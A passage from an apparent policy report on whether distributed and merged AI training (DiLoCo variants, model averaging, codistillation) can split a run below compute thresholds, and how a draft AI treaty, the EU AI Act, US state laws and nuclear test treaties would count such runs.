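"Model soups", which gave souping its name, also start from one pre-trained model. Douillard and colleagues describe researchers fine-tuning copies of the model on different tasks or with different settings, then averaging the copies. If only the settings differ, the copies learn much the same things from the same data. Their average can be better than any single copy but still much worse than a model trained on new data with their combined compute. A successful soup is therefore weak evidence that a developer can split a large run into pieces.

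Margaret Li and colleagues studied a case closer to pre-training in *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022). They first trained a "seed" language model, then made copies and trained each on a different kind of text. A developer can run all the resulting experts and combine their predictions, or average their weights into one model. Combining predictions worked about equally well with a wide range of seed models, but the seed phase was important for averaging the weights. The experts could be useful models even when their weights did not average well.

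Developers also average checkpoints within a single pre-training run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six, which were 25 steps apart and spanned about 8 billion tokens. The average was better than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains in German and small losses in English from similar merges. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also averages successive checkpoints, and a review in *Extra-Merge* (2026) recommends simple averaging as the baseline for such work.

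Each later checkpoint already contains what the earlier ones learned, so averaging them reduces noise but doesn't combine the results of separate training. The final checkpoint alone would be nearly as good. These results therefore don't show that workers can pre-train separately and merge once. In Schedule C, the final model has to combine what four workers learned separately over 90 days.

### When two copies can be averaged

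Researchers use the idea of linear mode connectivity to describe when averaging works. If two copies have weights θ1 and θ2, every mixture (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2, with α between 0 and 1, lies on the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two copies' losses:

barrier = max over α of [loss((1 − α)θ1 + αθ2) − (1 − α) × loss(θ1) − α × loss(θ2)]

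The copies are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. In that case, the loss at their average, the point α = 1/2, is no higher than the mean of their losses. In the earlier example with valleys at −1 and 1, the barrier is 1, which is the loss midway between them.

e can be low even when the barrier is low. Suppose that the four workers in the standing example finish in the same valley and their average is exactly as good as each of them. The average would then be no better than a model trained with one worker's 0.9e24 FLOP, so e would be only 0.25 and the other three workers would have added nothing. A one-time merge is useful only if the merged model is clearly better than each of the models that went into it.

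In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested how early copies of a network can separate and still remain connected. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, trained both to the end with the data in different orders, and measured the barrier between them. The copies finish in different valleys if k is too small, but in the same valley if they separate after an early unstable period.

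Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the random differences between the copies and changed only the weights of one copy. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to send two otherwise identical networks into different valleys, but the same change later had no such effect. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training made some language models less stable. The time four workers would have to train together before they could safely separate would therefore depend on the model and on how the developer trained it.

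DiLoCo nevertheless works from random weights. Douillard and colleagues found that skipping the 24,000 steps of ordinary training worsened perplexity by only about 0.1. This fits the other results if the workers merge before their small differences grow into different solutions. Kwok and colleagues did not merge their copies during training, whereas DiLoCo's workers restart from shared weights every H steps.

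Merging fails most clearly when the copies start from different random weights, as McMahan and colleagues found with digit-recognition networks. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) explains one cause. A network's internal units have no fixed order, so two networks can perform the same calculation with their units numbered differently. Averaging their weights then mixes units that do different jobs.

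Researchers can sometimes repair this by matching the units before they average. In the same study, matching and rescaling the units of small networks trained on the same task removed almost the whole barrier, leaving about 0.001. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models from different bases need this kind of matching, while models that share part of their training can often do without it. A treaty that assumed separately started models cannot be merged would thus depend on an obstacle that researchers have already largely removed for small networks. Those results do not establish whether matching would work for four language models of 40 billion parameters.

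### From a few thousand steps to a third of the run

The longest interval that Douillard and colleagues tested, 2,000 steps, would last about 4.6 hours in the standing example, compared with 30 days in Schedule B. Theory offers only a rough guide to scaling this result to a longer run. If the interval grew with the square root of the run's length, as in Stich's proof, 2,000 steps would become about 7,700, or 18 hours. If the interval could stay the same share of the run, 2,000 of 64,000 steps, it would last 2.8 days. Both figures are far below 30 days, and neither rule has been proven for language models.

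The most direct evidence on very long intervals comes from *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 76.9 million parameters from scratch on patient records from three American health systems. The model had the same architecture as a language model but predicted the next medical event instead of the next word. Each health system trained its own copy in one pass through its data, and the researchers merged the copies 1, 5, 10 or 50 times.

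Most of the improvement came within the first five to ten merges, and the result was close to that of a model trained on all the data in one place. With five merges, each interval covers a fifth of the run, not far from the third in Schedule B. This suggests that periodic merging can still help at intervals far longer than those in the DiLoCo experiments.

The test was not very demanding, however. Burkhart and colleagues judged the models by how well simple classifiers could use their internal representations to predict 12 medical outcomes. Even training on the pooled data improved these predictions only modestly over training at a single health system, raising the main accuracy score from 0.810 to 0.816 in the extended version of their training. A poor merge could lose that whole gain and barely lower the score. The scores therefore don't indicate how much compute a developer would waste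 by merging a general language model five times.

In *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data*, Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With the number of training steps fixed, more merges gave a lower loss on new text. In their theory, however, the guaranteed limit on the gap between training loss and test loss becomes weaker as merges become more frequent. They caution that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test loss.

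*KALAVAI* (2026) combined language models that had trained separately on different subjects, testing training periods from 50 to 20,000 steps. The benefit of combining them first rose with the length of separate training and then fell. The workers in the standing example receive random shares of the same data, so the same turning point may not apply to them.

These studies are weak evidence for setting a limit. The model in the standing example is about 520 times as large as the one trained on hospital records, and none of the studies reports how much compute an equally good synchronized run would have needed. Any value of e for Schedules B and C is therefore a guess. A convincing test would train the same language model in separate runs that merge every few thousand steps, a few times per run, or only once, and compare each result with synchronized runs of several sizes. It would also have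 to vary how long the workers train together at the beginning.

That last variable matters because the evidence for an abrupt break concerns shared training more than frequency. Quality declines gradually as H rises from tens of steps to a few thousand. Averaging fails badly when the copies share no starting weights, and it may also fail when they separate too early and then train for a long time. Frequent merging prevents this by repeatedly giving the workers a new common starting point, which is part of why frequency matters.

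Schedule C could take two forms. In one, the workers begin with the same random weights and train separately for all 90 days. In the other, they synchronize at every step for the first nine days and then train separately for 81. The experiments by Frankle and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that the second version is much more likely to produce a usable merge. But its longest interval between merges is still 90% of the run, so a cutoff at one merge a week or a month would classify both versions the same way, even if one produced a strong model and the other a useless one.

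## What counts as a synchronization

A treaty with a frequency cutoff might count workers as part of one run if they synchronize at least every N steps. This rule is clear enough for DiLoCo, because all the workers share one interval, H, to compare with N. Several newer methods have no single interval. Engineers developed them to cope with slow networks and failing chips, so developers may well use them whether or not a treaty exists.

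### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo's workers exchange the whole model at once, which briefly puts a heavy load on the network. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them at different steps. In one of their examples, H is 100 and the model has two fragments. The workers exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment goes 100 steps between exchanges, but the workers exchange one of the two every 50 steps.

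With N at 75, the four workers in the standing example would be one run if any exchange counted as a synchronization, but four runs if each fragment had to meet the limit. They would never synchronize if only an exchange of the whole model counted. *DreamDDP* (2025) describes a similar method in which the workers exchange every layer once within H steps, but their complete models differ throughout training.

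A rule under which Streaming DiLoCo never synchronizes would be hard to defend. With H = 100, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as data-parallel training (2.45), while the workers exchanged 400 times less data. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters. Counting any exchange as a synchronization would be too broad, however, because workers that shared only one small layer would become a single run.

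A better measure is how long the workers take to exchange most of the model. "Most" works better than "all" because some methods, such as WASH and Sparta, exchange a random subset of the weights each time. If the four workers exchanged a random 1% of their weights at every step, they would cover half the model in about 69 steps and 99% of it in about 460. Reaching the last of its 40 billion weights would take roughly 2,400 steps.

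A definition of synchronization also has to refer to the effect on the weights, because workers can exchange data without using it. In Streaming DiLoCo, workers keep training during an exchange, then blend the result with their own newer weights in a proportion set by α. At α = 0.5, a worker takes the average of its own weights and the shared ones. At α = 1, it keeps only its own weights, which Douillard and colleagues describe as equivalent to no communication.

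### Workers that report at different times

In Streaming DiLoCo, the workers still have to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement so that one broken chip does not hold up the other workers. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights. It waits until a minimum number of workers, which can be as low as one, have reported, allows a short grace period for others, and then merges what it has received. The model has 24 fragments, each due for an update every 24 steps, so the syncer updates one fragment per step.

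Suppose three workers in the standing example keep to this schedule while the fourth loses contact for 5,000 steps, about half a day. If N is 500, the draft rule could count the three workers as one run of 2.7e24 FLOP and exclude the fourth. But when the fourth reconnects, it receives the updates it missed and contributes again, so its training still ends up in the final model.

A minimum of one worker causes another difficulty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that without the grace period, the syncer usually merged one worker at a time. The workers then influence one another only through the shared weights, so a rule that counts only the moments when several workers average together would find few. With eight workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, training this way gave an average score of 51.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 54.4 when the syncer waited for all eight. Adding the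 grace period raised the score to 55.3.

Workers can also join for part of training. In another experiment, the number of workers rose from 4 to as many as 16 whenever spare chips were available, with no loss on the benchmarks. A definition should say that these temporary workers' compute counts, since their work goes into the same model.

The main test used eight workers to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. This took 3e22 FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than a hundredth of the compute in the standing example. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data-parallel training. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, according to its announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The announcement also describes mixing chips of different generations in "a single training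 run", but a treaty could define that term differently than the developer does.

### Mixing without full agreement

Decoupled DiLoCo still has one authoritative set of weights. In gossip methods, workers can average their weights with only a few others at a time, and there may be no moment when all of them have the same weights. Suppose four workers have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for some weight. If the first two average and the last two average, the values become 2, 2, 6 and 6. These are closer together, but they have not reached the common average of 4, and they diverge again as soon as training resumes.

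Factored Gossip DiLoCo, developed by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, splits each synchronization into two kinds of mixing. The first averages the workers' weights while training continues. The second pauses training to average the workers' latest changes. Either can involve all workers or only random pairs. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that eight workers trained on 30 billion tokens, with H = 100 for every method except data-parallel training.

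| Method | Do all workers ever hold the same weights after training starts? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | At every step | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo | Every 100 steps | 15.52 |
| Background mixing among all, pauses in pairs | No | 15.60 |
| Both kinds of mixing in pairs | No | 15.83 |
| Background mixing among all, no pauses | No | 15.91 |

If synchronization meant that all workers held the same weights, DiLoCo with H = 100 could count as one run, while the method in the third row would count as eight. Their perplexities differ by only 0.5%, so exact agreement between workers evidently has little effect on the quality of the model.

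Negotiators might instead require the workers' weights to stay within some distance of one another. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that the distance between weights did not track training performance. Differences between the workers' predictions tracked performance much better, but they depend on the text used for the comparison. A simpler test is whether each worker's training has affected the others. But when eight workers mix in pairs, one worker's training needs at least three rounds, or 300 steps, to reach all the others. Such a run would meet a limit of 200 steps between exchanges, but not a limit of 200 steps for each worker's training to affect every other worker.

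### Intervals that change

In the methods above, the developer sets the schedule in advance. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval according to how far the workers drift and how well their changes agree. When a 215-million-parameter model was trained for 50,000 steps with eight workers, the intervals grew from 500 steps to 750, with a remainder of 250 at the end. The table compares AutoLoCo with ordinary DiLoCo and with Linear Interval, an older schedule that makes each interval ten steps longer than the one before.

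| Schedule | Merges | Shortest interval | Mean interval | Longest interval | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2.802 |
| Linear Interval | 100 | 10 | 500 | 990 | 2.869 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 250 | 685 | 750 | 2.784 |

AutoLoCo had a lower loss than DiLoCo with 27% fewer merges, though data-parallel training had an even lower loss of 2.723. In a smaller test with four workers, varying only the intervals between merges made the loss slightly worse, and AutoLoCo did better than DiLoCo only after it also adjusted the outer optimizer. He and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, where AutoLoCo needed 49 merges and DiLoCo needed 65.

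With N at 700, AutoLoCo's workers would count as one run by the shortest or mean interval between synchronizations, and as eight by the longest. The shortest interval is clearly the wrong choice, because two merges in quick succession would make the workers count as one run for the whole of training. The mean can be just as misleading. If the workers in the standing example synchronized at every step for 45 days, then trained separately for 45 days and merged once, the mean interval would be two steps and the longest would be 468,750.

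The longest interval has the opposite weakness. If N were 500 and Schedule A's workers missed one of their 1,875 merges, one interval would last 1,000 steps and the training would no longer count as one run.

A treaty could avoid all three problems by applying the cutoff to each part of the training. The workers' compute would be counted jointly for periods with short intervals and separately for periods with longer ones, so one missed merge would barely change a worker's total. In the 45-day example, each worker would be responsible for the 1.8e24 FLOP of the joint period plus its own 0.45e24, or 2.25e24 in all. That is well over a limit of 1e24, though it leaves out the 1.35e24 that the other three workers used in the second half.

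AutoLoCo sets its synchronization intervals in tokens, because one step can process more text than another. For the same reason, tokens, or the FLOP each worker uses between exchanges, would suit a treaty better than steps.

### Frequent merges within a site, rare merges between sites

Nested methods use two or more intervals at once. In *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025), workers send their changes to a server in their own region after H local steps. After applying K of these changes, the regional server sends the accumulated result to a global server and later blends the global weights into its own. Kim and colleagues report that HALoS converged up to 7.5 times faster than DiLoCo over slow networks. That figure measures time, so it does not show that HALoS needed less compute.

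Suppose the standing example has two sites with two workers each, and the workers merge every 50 steps within a site and every 5,000 steps between sites. With N at 500, there are two runs of 1.8e24 FLOP each. The draft rule can handle this case if we apply it to pairs of workers and then group all those that are linked, but "the workers' interval" is undefined until the rule specifies which workers.

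In other nested methods, even the interval between sites is hard to state. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) gives each regional cluster its own rate of exchange with the global server and lowers the rates as training goes on. In a simulation with 100 sites, this used up to 3.9 times less energy than having every site report directly to one server. Under a fixed cutoff, such a system could begin as one run and end as several. *Birch SGD* (2025) includes a nested method in which clusters synchronize when their combined local steps reach a set total. If that total were 2,000, four workers of different speeds might take 800, 600, 400 and 200 steps, so two would exceed a limit of 500.

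### Compression and distillation

All of these methods combine weights or changes in weights, even if some do so one worker at a time, and compression does not alter this. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss in quality when they cut each number in the exchanged updates to four bits, but setting some of the numbers to zero did reduce quality. A definition limited to averaging would cover compressed and partial updates, as long as it did not require full precision or the whole model. Defining synchronization by the amount of data exchanged would be unwise, since exchanging 400 times less data made no difference to the loss in Streaming DiLoCo.

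In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's outputs. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes codistillation, in which several networks learn to imitate one another while all of them are still training. Each worker occasionally receives copies of the others' weights, runs them on its own data and adjusts its own weights, without any averaging, so that its predictions move closer to theirs. The copies can be rather old, because using out-of-date predictions had little or no effect on the final model.

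*A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) compares this with a version in which the workers exchange only predictions. Both versions were competitive with data-parallel training on image recognition, and codistillation also came close on translation. The models tested were far smaller than the standing example, so these results do not establish how much a large language model would benefit from the other workers' compute.

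A definition limited to averaging would not cover codistillation. This gap may be less useful to a developer than it appears, because running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text. If each worker in the standing example ran the other three copies on all its data, its compute would double from 0.9e24 to 1.8e24 FLOP. Running just one other copy would bring it to 1.2e24. In either case, each worker would exceed the limit on its own, but only if the treaty counted the compute used to run other copies, which the 6ND formula leaves out.

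A definition of synchronization that covered every kind of distillation would be too broad. Developers often train models on text that other models have written, so the definition could count two companies' models as one run because one had learned from the other's published output.

### What a definition has to fix

A revised rule might read: "Two workers belong to one run during any period when each worker's training changes most of the other's weights, directly or through other workers or servers, with no gap longer than N. All compute they use in that period counts together."

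The revised rule covers any exchange that changes the weights, including averaging and codistillation. The influence must run in both directions, so using a finished model's outputs to train a new one does not count. A developer could therefore train several models in sequence, each learning from the last, without having to add up their compute. Negotiators would need a separate rule for distillation to close that gap.

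The words "through other workers or servers" cover workers that synchronize through the syncer, by gossip or by nested methods. The negotiators would still have to specify whether N applies to each exchange or to the time one worker's updates take to reach another. Applying it to each exchange is simpler and puts more workers in the same run.

If a synchronization must cover "most" of the model, that could mean half the weights or 90% of them. With a low threshold, workers that share only a small part of their models would count as one run. If the threshold is high, a developer could leave a few layers out of every exchange and have the workers counted as separate runs.

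The revised rule applies to each stretch of training, and N would be a number of tokens or FLOP per worker. The rule must also cover workers that lose contact by accident. If such a worker returns and its training enters the shared model, the simplest solution is to count the compute it used while away.

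## How legal texts decide what is one run or one event

Neither the main AI laws nor the MIRI draft mentions a synchronization interval. The laws set limits per model, so the interval hardly affects how they apply. The MIRI draft sets limits per training run but doesn't define where a run begins or ends. Negotiators who want to use time to decide when several acts count as one would have to borrow from other fields, such as nuclear testing and securities law.

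### What the MIRI draft counts

Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Article IV bans any run above the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues specify how to count operations. If the chips use a number format other than the usual 16-bit one, the developer must report the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. But they give no rule for deciding which operations belong to the same run.

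The definition fits processes of any size. A single optimizer step optimizes an AI's parameters, and so does a day of training, one worker's 90 days, or the combined work of all four workers. This makes it hard for a developer to claim that an activity is not training, but an inspector can't use the definition to count runs.

Article II also defines pre-training as "the training run by which an AI's parameters are initially optimized", which suggests that each AI has exactly one pre-training run. If the AI is the merged model in the standing example, that run must include all four workers, since none of them produced the merged weights alone. However, the draft defines AI so broadly that each worker's copy is also an AI before the merge, with its own pre-training run.

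Article II also lists "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" among its examples of training runs. In such a search, a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, to find which work best. The versions normally exchange no weights. If a whole search can be one run, so can four workers that train separately for 90 days. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because Scher and colleagues may have meant only that training during a search still counts as training.

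The same gap exists for training done in sequence. The draft limits each post-training run to 1e23 FLOP, but Article IV doesn't add successive runs together. Read literally, it would let a developer pre-train a model with 1e24 FLOP and then do ten post-training runs of 0.9e23 FLOP each, for a total of 1.9e24. Scher and colleagues say they want to prevent large modifications of existing models, but ten smaller modifications in a row could have the same effect.

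Under Article II, the treaty's members must assume that any development that breaks the limits without explicit authorization is aimed at creating superintelligence. They would have to assume this about the developer's training if the four workers counted as one unauthorized run, but the developer would have done nothing wrong if they counted as four approved runs.

The treaty's technical body could propose a better definition, but either the United States or China could veto it. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of that body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds for up to thirty days, but not the definition of a run. Lowering the Strict Threshold to 0.5e24 FLOP would stop the four workers, but a developer could respond by using eight workers of 0.45e24 each.

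*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the same proposal. It defines a training run in the same words but has different procedures. A majority of a 15-member council could approve a new definition. Planned training would count as approved if the treaty body neither responded to the developer's report within 30 days nor asked for more time. Four workers that a developer reported separately could then start before anyone decided whether they were one run.

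### Schedules A, B and C under the draft

International lawyers interpret treaties by the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the convention but generally accepts these rules as customary law.

Training under Schedule A, where the workers merge every 69 minutes, is best read as one run. A developer could argue that the workers are separate runs because each has its own copy of the weights, its own optimizer and its own share of the data. But workers in ordinary data-parallel training also hold separate copies. If that were enough to make separate runs, almost every large run would count as many small ones, and the Strict Threshold would limit very little.

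Schedule B, with merges on days 30, 60 and 90, is harder to classify, but the developer is still in breach under most readings. If each merge ends a run, each worker's first run uses 0.3e24 FLOP, well below the Strict Threshold. In the second month, however, the workers train an already pre-trained model, so each worker's next 0.3e24 FLOP is arguably a post-training run at three times the permitted size.

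Suppose the merges do not end a run. On day 30 every worker switches to averaged weights that took 1.2e24 FLOP to train, which is already above the limit. To keep Schedule B lawful, the developer would have to treat each worker's 90 days as a single run of 0.9e24 FLOP and ignore the two times the worker continued from weights that the other three had helped to produce.

Schedule B is better read as one run, although the developer has one other argument for counting twelve, of 0.3e24 each. Article II describes pre-training as what happens before any adaptation to particular tasks, and the workers in Schedule B train on general text throughout, so each month could count as a fresh pre-training run. But this fits badly with the word "initially" in the same definition, because the weights are no longer in their initial state after the first month.

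Schedule C is the difficult case. For 90 days, four processes each optimize their own set of weights independently, and then the developer averages the results. Averaging four copies of 40 billion weights takes about 2e11 operations, which is 50 billion times less than the draft's reporting threshold. It is doubtful whether this merge is a training run, since it involves neither gradients nor search. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the developer has carried out four permitted runs and one trivial calculation.

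The case for treating Schedule C as one run rests mainly on the treaty's purpose. The draft uses compute as a proxy for a model's ability. Counting Schedule C as four runs defeats that purpose if the merged model is as good as one from an undivided run of 2.3e24 FLOP, but not if the merge adds nothing and the model is only as good as one trained by a single worker with 0.9e24 FLOP. This argument therefore depends on the efficiency factor e, which is still a guess for Schedule C.

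There is also a traditional but disputed principle that a tribunal should resolve doubts about a treaty in favour of the state under the obligation. Together with the literal wording, this slightly favours the four-run reading for Schedule C. The two readings are close enough that rival governments could each adopt the one that suited them, which is a serious defect in a treaty between states that do not trust each other.

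The draft requires each member state to prevent every entity within its jurisdiction, whether company or government body, from conducting a run above the thresholds. If one company controls all four workers, its home government is responsible even if three of the workers are abroad. If four companies in four countries each train one copy and agree to merge them, each government has jurisdiction over only one company, which used no more than 0.9e24 FLOP. If the training is one run, all four governments would be in breach, but Article IV has no rule for dividing the responsibility among them.

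### When chips count as one cluster

Scher and colleagues took more care over when a group of chips counts as one. Their draft requires governments to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. The definition covers any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used type of AI chip. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

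- they are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines that house them exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The bandwidth test depends on the capacity of the connection, so the workers' synchronization schedule doesn't affect the result. Four workers at distant sites could meet the test under Schedule C if their connections were fast enough, and fail it under Schedule A if they were not.

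The shared-workload test is more relevant. Under Schedule A, the four workers are clearly networked to perform a workload together, since they could not follow the schedule otherwise. Schedule B probably meets the test too. Its workers rarely use the network, but the test has no minimum frequency of use. Under Schedule C, the developer could argue that the four groups of chips perform separate workloads and only their results are combined. The counterargument is that training the merged model is one workload, to which all four groups contribute.

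The answer would not change the compute limits, because Article IV applies to runs and does not mention clusters. Inspectors would also monitor the workers either way. To use 0.9e24 FLOP in 90 days, a worker needs at least seven times the capacity of 16 H100s, so each worker is a covered cluster on its own. The cluster definition determines which chips inspectors monitor, but it does not determine how many runs those chips are carrying out.

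Article V also explicitly prohibits governments from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to avoid the requirement to consolidate them, or to make a set of chips fall outside the definition of a covered cluster. Chips in groups too small to be covered may stay outside monitored facilities only if nobody rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training.

Article IV has no such rule for compute. A developer's lawyer could argue that Scher and colleagues knew how to prohibit splitting and chose not to do so for training runs. A government's lawyer could reply that Article V shows a general intention to prevent it. The draft's commentary supports the government's argument, since it says the limit on cluster size should be low enough to make it difficult to distribute training across several smaller sets of chips. Article VIII also restricts research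 on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but that restriction does not determine how to count the compute of a developer who uses an existing method.

Drafters could easily add a rule modelled on Article V that bars developers from dividing training to keep a run below a threshold. Because it depends on motive, the rule would not cover a developer who had separate sites for other reasons.

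### Laws that count by model

The EU AI Act avoids most of these problems because it applies its threshold to a model rather than to a training run. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative" compute used for its training exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the start of the act, adds that this includes compute used for all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data (training material generated by other models).

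Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, if a provider creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. The same applies if the provider starts training from an existing model's weights. Schedules A, B and C therefore all have a total of 3.6e24 FLOP. With twelve such workers instead of four, the total would be 1.08e25 FLOP and the merged model would cross the European threshold, even with only one merge.

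The provider's other duties also depend on the total. It must estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins and track it afterwards. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. A provider that trained twelve separate copies and later decided to merge them would have to notify the Commission once it made that decision, even though the merge would take almost no compute.

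The guidelines still use the idea of a run to determine when a model's lifecycle begins. The starting point is "the large pre-training run", which the Commission describes as the foundational training that builds a model's general capabilities. The Commission acknowledges that merging, distillation and similar techniques make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore interprets "model" broadly and treats later development by the same provider as part of the same lifecycle. Schedule C has four large pre-training runs, but they all start on the same day, so the ambiguity doesn't change when the lifecycle begins.

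Distillation is a bigger gap because the Commission allows providers to leave out the compute used to train the parent model, the one being imitated. If the four workers used codistillation instead of averaging, each could be a separate model whose total excludes the training of the other three. The compute used to generate the other workers' outputs might still count, because a provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must include the compute used to generate it, even for examples it later discards. The guidelines therefore cover averaging however infrequent it is, but only partly cover learning from another model's outputs.

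The guidelines also exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute spent on failed experiments. A developer that trained ten copies and merged four would therefore probably not have to count the other six. This seems reasonable, since those six did not contribute to the merged weights, although they may have helped the developer choose the best four.

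The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines. Its reading also follows naturally from the word "cumulative" in the act, so a provider would find it hard to persuade the court that averaging resets the count.

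California's SB 53 is less explicit. It applies to a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. This works well for training in sequence. But if four workers use 3e25 operations each and merge once, for a total of 1.2e26, a developer could call one worker's training the original run and the merge a later modification that took almost no compute. The better reading is that all four workers' compute was used to train the merged model, and the law's list of what the count includes doesn't rule this out. No court appears to have ruled on this.

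New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also applied to models. It covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It did not mention merging. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so Schedule C probably raises the same question in both states.

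President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required reports on any model trained with more than 1e26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce defined more detailed conditions. It contained no guidance on how to treat merged models.

The order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 1e20 operations per second. A cluster had to meet all of these conditions, whereas chips count as a network under the MIRI draft if they meet any one of its tests. Four workers at separate sites would have been separate clusters under the order even if they had synchronized at every step.

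| Text | What the compute threshold applies to | Schedule C at a size where the count matters |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | A training run | Unclear, perhaps four runs |
| EU AI Act with the guidelines | A model, explicitly including merged weights | One total |
| California SB 53 | A model, including later modifications | Probably one total |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | A model, with a separate rule for distillation | Probably one total |
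| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A model | Probably one total |

The MIRI draft is the only text in the table that would ban training, and the only one that counts by run. One likely reason is that a ban has to take effect before training is complete, when the final model doesn't yet exist. Regulators can apply a law that requires a developer to publish information about a model after training, once it is clear which weights went into it, but an inspector who must approve four workers in advance cannot know for certain whether the developer will merge them.

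### The loopholes that lawyers have examined

Merging has received little attention even from people who look for gaps in compute thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques: fine-tuning, reusing a model to train another, expanding a model with new parameters, and using more compute when the model answers a request. Merging is not one of the four, though they present these as examples and mention that other techniques exist.

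Two of their cases nevertheless resemble the four workers. In one, a developer trains a model to just below a compute threshold, then fine-tunes it on general data with another large amount of compute. In the other, the developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains those. In each case, both stages can stay below the threshold while their sum exceeds it. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the stages would probably count together under the AI Act, but that it was unclear whether they would under Executive Order 14110. They also noted that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above its threshold.

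For fine-tuning, they propose to count the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether the developer uses it all at once or in several instalments. They derive this figure from how loss falls as compute grows. On their estimate, an improvement of 2% in loss is the smallest that a developer could reliably distinguish from chance, and it requires this much extra compute:

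0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4% more.

By the same standard, a merged model in Schedule C would be detectably better than a single worker's model if it was worth at least 1.144 × 0.9e24 = 1.03e24 FLOP. Out of a total of 3.6e24 FLOP, this corresponds to an e of 0.29. If e is higher than that, Pistillo and Villalobos's reason for counting extensive fine-tuning is also a reason to count the other three workers.

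Their remedy for reused models is to lower the threshold by the amount of compute a technique saves, which can be a factor of ten for distillation. This would not work for merging, because merging rarely synchronized workers generally wastes compute. The problem is that a rule may count the compute in four separate places, so the solution has to be a rule about adding those counts together.

### When several explosions are one

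The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numerical limits. It also raises the same problem as the four workers, because a limit on each test requires a definition of one test. If a government set off two 100-kiloton devices almost simultaneously, that could count as one prohibited test or two permitted ones.

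The two governments first defined such cases for non-military explosions. The Soviet Union was interested in using rows of nuclear charges to dig canals, which requires several explosions at nearly the same time. Under the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, two or more explosions form a group if they meet both of these conditions:

- no more than five seconds pass between one explosion and the next;
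- straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each can connect all the points where the explosives are placed.

Both conditions allow chains. Four explosions in a row, each 30 kilometres and four seconds from the next, would form one group, although the first and last are 90 kilometres and 12 seconds apart. This resembles treating two workers as linked when they influence each other only through a third.

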